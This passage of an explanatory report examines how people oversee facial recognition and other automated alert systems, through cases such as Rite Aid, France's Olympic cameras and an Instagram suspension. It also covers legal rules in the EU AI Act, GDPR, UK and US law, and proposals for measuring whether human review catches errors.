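Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. Each alert from the system came with an instruction. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took the company to court. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but said it disagreed with them. It also said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of shops and had ended it before the investigation began.

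According to the FTC (2023), an alert on an employee's phone usually showed the stored photograph, the new image and an instruction, which employees were supposed to follow if they believed the match was accurate. For most watchlist entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions were to watch the customer, escort them to the pharmacy counter or call 911 immediately.

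This was human support, since the software couldn't remove anyone from a shop. But the company had already chosen the action when it added the person to the watchlist, so the employee's main task was to judge whether the faces matched. Rite Aid gave employees little help with that. Alerts generally left out the similarity score. Company policy called for an hour or two of training, which the shops rarely documented. The training material mostly explained how to use the software and didn't cover how to compare faces.

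Checking identity wouldn't have solved the problem either, because most entries had no name. A customer often couldn't have used a driving licence to show that the match was wrong. Staff recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a match to a nameless entry.

Some of the matches were clearly implausible. Employees in the Bronx added one photograph in May 2020, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and it was always "Bad Match", but the entry stayed active. An employee in Los Angeles comparing two photographs couldn't have seen this pattern, but someone with access to the company's records could have found it quickly. Baum and Laux proposed having a separate person look across many decisions to do this kind of work.

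Human judgement sometimes led employees to treat customers more harshly than instructed. When an alert told employees to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them. A machine that simply followed the instructions would have treated those customers better.

One alert matched a Black woman with a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. In another case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, so nobody can calculate how often they caught a false match.

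Rite Aid didn't tell customers that it used facial recognition and instructed employees not to reveal it. A customer who was thrown out could complain, but might not know that a photograph on a watchlist was the reason, or that the same photograph could cause them problems at the next shop.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), signed by a judge that February, bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online retail for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs and videos it had used, and any models or algorithms derived from them, and instruct outside companies that had received them to do the same. The order counts a security system as automated "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being", so Rite Aid couldn't avoid the order by arguing that an employee checked each match.

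The order allows Rite Aid to use other biometric security systems, such as voice recognition, under certain conditions. The company must monitor them for risks to customers and stop using any whose risks it can't control, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. HIPAA Journal reported that it must also tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of an alert, and investigate their complaints. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so there will be little evidence of how well these conditions work.

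### France's Olympic cameras

France set legal limits on the software before its trial began. A law of May 2023 allowed police and transport operators to use video analysis at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, including the 2024 Olympics, until 31 March 2025. A decree listed eight things the software could be used to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, crowd surges, overcrowding, a person on the ground after a fall, movement in the wrong direction and entry into a restricted area. The law prohibited facial recognition and didn't allow an alert by itself to justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual.

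When the software raised an alert, an operator in a control room looked at the video and decided whether to send someone. This arrangement counts as human support on paper and, as far as the official evaluation shows, in practice.

The evaluation committee, led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior French administrative judge, reported in early 2025 that the software's performance varied widely between uses and locations. It did fairly well at detecting people in restricted areas or moving the wrong way, but was less dependable at judging crowd density. At the national railway company SNCF, the software raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of these, 62% were false and only 21 were relevant, so staff looked at about 13 alerts for every relevant one. The other 80 or so were presumably real objects that needed no response.

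That ratio may be tolerable when a mistake only makes an operator glance at a screen. If each alert had automatically closed a platform, the software would have caused about 250 unnecessary closures. Despite the figures for abandoned objects, Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, called the trial's results positive in September 2024 and supported continuing it.

Parliament voted in 2025 to extend the trial to March 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension that April because it had too little to do with the transport security bill that contained it. The Council did not rule on whether such surveillance is acceptable. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which the Senate passed in June 2025. The original authorisation had expired, so the trial could not resume until that bill became law.

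### An Instagram account

On 4 June 2025, Instagram suspended the account of David, a man from Aberdeen, for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. He appealed the same day. Instagram's owner, Meta, then made the ban permanent and disabled his Facebook and Messenger accounts, which held more than ten years of messages and photographs. Meta restored his account about a month later, after the BBC raised the case with its press office, and apologised for getting it wrong.

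Meta says it uses both people and technology to find accounts that break its rules, but it declined to discuss the case with the BBC. It is unclear whether a person reviewed David's account before it was suspended or when he first appealed. The first review that clearly involved a person came after a journalist intervened. If software made the original decision, as many suspended users suspect, the suspension was human-out-of-the-loop with an appeal afterwards.

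There is a serious argument for suspending such accounts before a person reviews them. Someone using an account to exploit children can do grave harm before a reviewer looks at it, and most wrongly suspended users can get their accounts back. This is a reason to suspend accounts quickly, but it doesn't justify slow appeals. A disabled account can't be used to do further harm while a person examines the evidence, so making David wait a month protected nobody.

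Restoring an account doesn't necessarily prevent the next mistake either. In September 2025 an Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg sued Meta, saying that Facebook had repeatedly disabled his accounts for impersonating the company's founder. Each time, he had to prove that he was using his own name. The Bronx photograph at Rite Aid similarly caused repeated errors because "Bad Match" reports didn't lead anyone to remove it.

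### Review after the effect

For an appeals process, let *k* be the share of wrongly affected people who know enough to complain, *a* the share of those who do, and *r* the share of their complaints that succeed. Then

share of wrong actions corrected = k · a · r

Suppose 90% of people who are wrongly singled out know why, a third of those complain and half of the complaints succeed. Appeals would then correct 15 of every 100 wrong actions. The two reviewers with a veto in the earlier example stopped 42 of 100, before anyone was harmed. If only 10% of people knew why they had been singled out, as might happen in a shop with a secret watchlist, appeals would correct fewer than two.

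| Case | Level in practice | Time to stop the action | Could it be undone? | Did the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County | Human support | 17 minutes from the cancellation to the first officer's arrival | No | Only when police arrived |
| Rite Aid | Human support, with the action chosen in advance | Until the employee approached | A ban could be lifted, but not a public accusation | Of the confrontation, but often not the reason |
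| French trial | Human support | Until the operator sent someone | Depended on the response | Of the cameras in general, but not of individual alerts |
| Instagram | Apparently human-out-of-the-loop | None | Mostly, after about a month | Yes, when the account was suspended |

David's case was well suited to an appeal because he knew about the suspension and the company could reverse it. The appeal still took a month and a call from the BBC. In Allen's case, the police found no weapon and let the students go, but no later decision could undo the search. The Baltimore Banner reported in November 2025 that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it had happened.

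The level of autonomy alone wouldn't have predicted who was harmed most. The Instagram suspension had the least human involvement beforehand, yet Meta could reverse most of it, while several people were involved before armed officers reached Allen. Because a school can't undo a police response, it has more reason to make sure a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert, whereas a platform that can restore an account has more reason to spend money on quick, competent appeals.

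The FTC's requirement to notify customers would raise *k*, but people also need enough detail to answer the accusation. An innocent user who is told only "You broke our rules on child exploitation" has almost no way to know which photograph or message to explain. A shop that showed a customer the stored image would make a false match easier to contest, though it might also reveal another person's photograph and alleged offence. To avoid this, the shop could have an employee who wasn't involved in the first decision compare the images and tell the customer the result.

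## What does the law require of the human?

Laws seldom use terms like "human on the loop". Some rules require only that a person can stop a system, while others require a person's agreement before anyone acts on an alert. Still others forbid police to rely on a match alone, and an officer can break these even after reviewing the match carefully. The EU's AI Act contains all three kinds of rule, but most of its rules on human oversight don't apply yet.

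### What an overseer must be able to do

The main duties in the AI Act, published in July 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which an annex lists by use. The list includes remote biometric identification, which covers live facial recognition and retrospective searches, but not software that only checks whether people are who they claim to be, such as a border gate that compares a traveller with their own passport. The entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the bank that froze an account at night either.

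Under Article 14, the "provider", usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
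- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

At the stadium, overriding an alert would let one man in, while the stop button would halt every gate. Someone has to decide in advance whether it is safer for the gates to stop open or closed. If a crush could develop outside, they should probably stop open, even though banned supporters could then walk in.

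None of these powers obliges the overseer to approve each action. The gate with a ten-second countdown could comply, because the reviewer can press "cancel". A gate that locks at once could also comply on a literal reading, because Article 14 lists reversing an output as an alternative to overriding it. A regulator might still demand more, because oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and setting. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a veto and no minimum share of mistakes that the overseer must catch.

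The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for the "deployer", the organisation using the system. The deployer must give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and must usually tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. A bank that gave the oversight role to an untrained employee, as in the OECD's credit-scoring example, would breach Article 26.

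### Two people for one match

Article 14(5) contains the AI Act's clearest approval requirement. A deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A stadium couldn't set its face matcher to lock a gate when a countdown ends, because locking the gate is an action based on the identification.

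The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to an explanatory recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Neither text requires the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. A check like the one at UK ports, which isn't blind, would therefore probably qualify.

A second check takes time. In the earlier example, two reviewers could make 600 checks a day and caught 70% of the false alerts they saw. If both had to confirm every match, they could finish only about 310 alerts a day. Wrong actions would fall from 18 a day to about three, assuming the reviewers' errors are independent, but the number of correct alerts that led to no action would rise from 360 to about 620.

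EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the second check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the main users of remote identification. If many countries adopt the exemption, the rule will mostly bind private operators, and EU data protection law already stops most of them from identifying passers-by without explicit consent or a specific legal basis. The Act's strictest approval rule may therefore apply to few systems.

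### Police searches, live and retrospective

The Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site, police may use it only when strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate or identify someone suspected of a serious offence listed in the Act. A country must also pass its own law before its police can rely on any of these exceptions.

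Even then, under *Article 5*, a court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

Retrospective searches have looser rules. When police use one to look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exception seems to cover a detective who has camera footage of a thief and wants a name. New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a search of this kind. The Act prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and police must document every search in the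 case file.

The authority has much less control when authorisation comes after the search, because it can no longer prevent it. A judge who refuses permission two days later can only order the police to stop and delete the data, and the detectives will already have seen the name.

The Act also forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of a live or retrospective identification system. An arrest would surely count, though a brief conversation in the street might not. An officer who compares the two photographs, agrees with the software and makes an arrest has used human judgement, but has no evidence beyond the output. The wording suggests that this arrest would be illegal, because the rule concerns what the decision is based on, not who made it.

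### What applies in December 2026

The restrictions on live police use have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the high-risk duties for biometric systems, among others, now start on 2 December 2027.

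One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Developers that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended rules, which cover a system already in use when the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private stadium that installs a face matcher in 2027 and never changes the matcher's design might never need a second reviewer.

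For now, the AI Act doesn't require EU police to seek authorisation for a retrospective search, and its ban on relying solely on the result isn't in force. An older EU directive on police data restricts fully automated decisions that harm someone. But it offers less protection when an officer glances at a match and then arrests someone, because the police can point to the officer's involvement.

### When a score is already the decision

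Outside policing, the main EU rule in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For biometric data used to identify someone, the exceptions apply only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

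European data protection regulators advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who presses "confirm" every time would fail that test. A reviewer with a veto could pass it for the alerts they examine, but is unlikely to pass it for the rest. If the 400 unchecked alerts a day in the earlier example led to significant actions, such as freezing accounts, each action would be a solely automated decision, and the bank would need one of the exceptions.

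The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but kept the details secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The national court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

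The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the credit agency would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was calculated. The case concerned credit, so applying it to other fields is an extrapolation, but the same reasoning could apply to a security company that sends face-match alerts to shops whose staff almost always eject the person. The company couldn't then avoid Article 22 just because a guard ejected the customer.

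It is also unclear how to tell when someone relies too heavily on an output. The Court set no percentage above which agreement with the system counts as over-reliance. Reviewers who follow 99% of alerts may be careless, or they may be carefully checking a system that is right 99% of the time. A regulator would need to know how they handle the false alerts to tell which.

### Britain's court rulings and planned law

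In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had twice been near its cameras in Cardiff. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Officers make both decisions before the scan, when no one is reviewing alerts yet.

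The force had also breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It argued that an officer always reviewed a match before anyone acted on it, but the judges didn't accept this as a substitute for those steps, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying others. The ruling doesn't prohibit any level of autonomy, but it means police can't use an officer's approval as an excuse for not testing the software.

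The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't fully define that phrase, but organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. For most personal data, the Act permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A bank could freeze an account with no human involved and offer a review afterwards. Decisions that use biometric data to identify someone still face tighter limits, similar to those in the EU.

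The government wants a dedicated law for facial recognition. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) set out its plans that November. The law would create specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use these technologies. According to the Home Office, police could use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people may be in the area, and the software would need independent testing for bias. A planned watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Shops and other businesses would have a separate code.

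These plans don't yet specify what an officer must do with an alert. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing whom the Home Office quotes in support, expects "a real police officer making the final decision". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both technologies, welcomed the plans but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into law and which it would leave to a code of practice. As of mid-November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the statutory safeguards.

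### American rulings on arrests

In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which requires police to have probable cause for an arrest. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that police can't arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence jailed for check fraud after a false match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he hadn't been at the bank.

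The judge also criticised what the detective, Ryan Kilmer, told the court that issued the arrest warrant. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the detective wouldn't have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The person who signs a warrant is another human approver, but can't judge a match without knowing that software produced the name.

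In this preliminary ruling, Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit and, at this stage, denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) already offers the state's police forces a policy template with the same principle, that facial recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause".

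A witness identification can make such a case much harder to win. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face match and the victim's selection of her photograph. In its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective without a trial. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, had argued in that case that a witness identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive", a problem that also arose in Trevis Williams's case. Police in Florida also used a match and a photo lineup to obtain the warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

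In *State v. Tolbert* (2025), a murder case on appeal, the ACLU of Ohio uses the comparison between a match and an anonymous tip against the police, arguing that a match, like such a tip, isn't enough for probable cause.

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams addresses the witness problem. Besides the arrest limits described earlier, it bars police from holding a photo lineup based solely on a facial recognition lead. Police first need independent and reliable evidence connecting the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used it to get an arrest warrant. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The agreement binds only Detroit, but it goes further than the Kentucky ruling because police need the additional evidence before they involve a witness.

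Federal guidance is less specific. M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office, covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for government decisions with significant effects. Agencies must train the people who operate such systems and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. An agency could meet the oversight requirement by requiring human approval or by giving a human a veto, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements in particular cases.

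The Department of Homeland Security had a stricter policy. In 2023 it barred its agencies from using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement, but Wired reported in 2026 that the department had removed its department-wide limits on facial recognition. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department, told 404 Media in 2025 that immigration officials treated a match from their phone app as "definitive". He said an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was a citizen. Such an officer would still make the final decision, but with instructions to trust the software over better evidence.

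### Which level each rule demands

| Rule | What it demands of people | Level it accepts | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, general duties | Someone can override, reverse or stop the system | On the loop; arguably also reversal afterwards | No, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm an identification before any action | In the loop, unless the law exempts police or border use | No, from December 2027 |
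| AI Act, Article 5, live police use | An authority permits each use; police need more than the match for an adverse legal decision | Human support or in the loop for such decisions; scanning can be automatic | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26(10), retrospective searches | An authority permits some searches, before or after; police need more than the match | Human support or in the loop for adverse legal decisions | No, from December 2027 |
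| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone is meaningfully involved in a significant decision | In the loop, or on the loop if the reviewer examines the case; out of the loop under the exceptions | Yes |
| UK data law of 2025 | Someone reviews a significant automated decision on request | Out of the loop for most data; tighter limits for biometrics | Yes |
| *Bridges* | Police limit their discretion and check for bias | Left open | Yes |
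| *Osorio* | Police corroborate a match before an arrest | Human support, but the officer's agreement isn't enough | A preliminary ruling |
| Detroit settlement | Police find independent evidence before a lineup or an arrest | Human support, but the officer's agreement isn't enough | Yes |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies provide suitable oversight | Left open | Issued April 2025 |

Article 14(5) is the only rule in the table that plainly excludes a countdown for any action. The rules on arrests don't need this exclusion because software can't arrest anyone. They concern the officer's reasons, so a police force can't comply just by adding a "confirm" button.

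### Can anyone meet these duties?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the EU's "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and calls the recent changes more cosmetic than real. On this view, the postponement gives companies more time to prepare for duties that will be just as heavy. The two-person check is a fair example of the burden, since an operator would have to roughly double its reviewers to handle the same number of alerts.

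Others doubt that the duties will protect people even if organisations comply. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can then make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed software and someone to blame when it fails. Practitioners interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* gave a milder warning that oversight isn't a complete safeguard, because it relies on a person with enough training and authority to notice that something is wrong.

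The experiments described earlier support much of this criticism. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but neither training nor instructions reliably prevent that bias. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent. An employer might infer competence from experience, but passport officers' years of service didn't predict their accuracy. Some of those officers did score well, so it is possible to meet the duty if "competence" means a good result on a realistic test, though the Act doesn't require such a test.

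Green instead proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. This requirement would be harder to meet with a job title or a training certificate.

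## What does on-the-loop supervision need in order to work?

A "cancel" button protects people only if it works in time and the reviewer can tell that an alert is wrong, is paying attention, and wants to stop the mistake. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build a definition from requirements like these. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have:

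- causal power: they can change the system or its effects enough to matter
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, the risk and what they can do about it
- self-control: they can decide on a course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests

On this account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, and an effective overseer must also have the right intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues do not specify those amounts.

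### The conditions at the gate

The stadium reviewer has causal power if pressing "cancel" keeps the gate open. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an intervention that nobody in the workplace acts on. A button that works for only a split second is little better. Causal power over an alert also has to extend to the people who act on it. In Baltimore County, officials cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, but this changed only the alert's status and didn't stop the principal or the police.

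People reviewing a stream of alerts may also run out of time. The two reviewers in the earlier example could have cancelled any of the day's 1,000 alerts, but had time to look at only 600. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers slow a system down. A "hold" button that paused every countdown while the queue was full would let reviewers check the other 400 alerts before their countdowns ended, though it would also delay the correct ones.

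For a face match, epistemic access requires at least two usable photographs. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input, which can matter just as much. When New York detectives searched with a photograph of Woody Harrelson, a reviewer could have noticed the problem only by knowing where the photograph came from. An alert screen could show the original camera frame beside the cropped face, the age of the stored photograph, and whether the reason for the watchlist entry still applies.

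Self-control is partly the employer's responsibility. A reviewer can lose it through lack of sleep, or because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control to stimulating work and autonomy on the job. The two reviewers in the earlier example have no time for a break. Giving each of them an hour of breaks would reduce their combined total of checked alerts from 600 to 540 and, if nothing else changed, raise the wrong actions under a veto from 58 to about 62. The breaks would offset this increase if rested reviewers caught at least 78% of the false alerts they checked, instead of 70%.

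Reviewers may also have conflicting aims. A bank employee whose bonus depends on fraud losses, but not on how many customers the bank wrongly locks out, has a reason to let every freeze go ahead. Sterz and colleagues note that people may also avoid overriding a system if they must file a report each time they do. An employer could reduce this incentive by also asking for a short reason for some of the decisions that reviewers don't override.

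### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) extends the idea of the "liability sponge" by comparing a person who takes the blame for a system's failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it.

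One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. They had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because the instruments that the designers had given them did not show the water level directly. Headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

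Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" for the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, according to Green's review of oversight policies. The three companies behind the facial recognition system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use a poorly tested system, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in a city with a large Black population.

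The Detroit investigators had a better chance to prevent the mistake than the plant operators did, because they could have looked for other evidence before the arrest. They share the responsibility under the test proposed by Sterz and colleagues. Blaming them doesn't absolve the chief, since several people can be responsible for the same outcome. A reviewer whose veto window closed while they were checking another gate would be in a different position, because they had no real chance to act.

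People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. An operator that wants its reviewers to feel responsible should therefore start by giving them real choices.

### Should an agency have to prove that oversight works?

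Green's objection that oversight rules make flawed systems look safe rests partly on the wording of the 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the restrictions encourage people to rubber-stamp the software's output, and that none of the seven policies defines "meaningful". Discretion can also make decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

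In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because there is no reason to use the score if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the concerns about its errors.

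Green's alternative would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, and would ban some uses, including all police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm has proved in tests. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that need little judgement. People should decide without the algorithm when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

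Green proposes that an agency planning to have people and software work together first test the combination in a laboratory, initially with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency would publish the results with its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

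This process also has limits. A laboratory test can't easily reproduce months of alerts that are nearly always correct, and approval in advance doesn't guarantee that staff will follow the rules. In New Orleans, police officers received Project NOLA's alerts for about two years despite the city's ordinance. Green does, however, call for continued monitoring after a system goes into use.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but argue against dismissing oversight before defining what would make it effective. Even Green cites a success in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues also describe a way to divide the work between software and people. The software produces a set of possible answers that very likely includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the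 software decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, limiting people's choices this way has made the joint decisions more accurate.

Baum and Laux also defend a human role, and they prefer a well-run veto to rubber-stamp approval. But their argument implies that a law that only adds a person to each decision may provide no real oversight.

These positions differ mainly on the burden of proof. Green would keep people involved rather than let the software run alone, but would presume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does. Sterz and colleagues don't claim that most reviewers already meet their four conditions. Green's demand is reasonable for face-match alerts, which an agency can test cheaply with pairs of photographs whose correct answers it knows.

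However, Green may be too pessimistic about checking face matches. Much of the evidence comes from judges using risk scores, and nobody can know whether a defendant they detained would have reoffended. Face matches have a correct answer, and untrained reviewers caught most of the false ones in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. But Green also objects that better oversight makes it easier to defend a surveillance system that shouldn't exist, and no test result can answer that objection.

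### Measuring whether a veto works

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that the reviewer has attended a course. An empirical test can show whether reviewers stop mistakes, but running one requires expertise. An operator could start with five measurements.

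| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts reviewed in time | Log when a reviewer finishes with each alert and when the action takes effect | A reviewer can open an alert without examining it |
| Detection rate | Plant known false alerts and count how many the reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Override rate | Divide the number of overridden alerts by the number reviewed | It depends on the system's accuracy as well as the reviewers' |
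| Time to stop the system | Hold unannounced drills | A daytime drill may hide problems on the night shift |
| Reach of a veto | Cancel test alerts and check who noticed | A good average can hide the one person who didn't |

An operator should publish both the share of alerts reviewed in time (*c* in the earlier model) and the detection rate (*d*). If reviewers catch 95% of the false alerts they check but check only a fifth of all alerts, they stop 19% of the false ones.

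If *d* is about 70%, estimating it to within roughly ten percentage points takes 80 planted errors. Two reviewers who each received one a day would together reach 80 in eight working weeks. Collecting 80 real errors would take eight years at the Metropolitan Police's recent rate of ten known false alerts a year.

The override rate is the easiest measure to misread. Let *p* be the share of reviewed alerts that are false, and *e* the share of correct alerts that reviewers wrongly reject. Then

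override rate = p · d + (1 − p) · e

The two reviewers in the earlier example override 7% of the alerts they check, because 10% are false and they catch 70% of those. Reviewers who overrode 7% of alerts at random would have the same override rate but catch only about four of the 60 false alerts instead of 42. With the Metropolitan Police's system, even a perfect reviewer would override fewer than 0.5% of alerts.

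According to Green, European and British guidance has treated a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove oversight is good, and recommends looking at the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews, and individual cases. An operator could have someone else recheck a sample of accepted and rejected alerts. Green also suggests checking whether overrides differ by race.

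The time it takes to stop the system matters most when one fault causes many false alerts. Suppose a faulty watchlist update produces five false alerts a minute. If a reviewer notices after 20 minutes but needs another ten to find someone with the authority to stop the system, the system will raise 150 false alerts, 50 of them after the reviewer noticed the fault.

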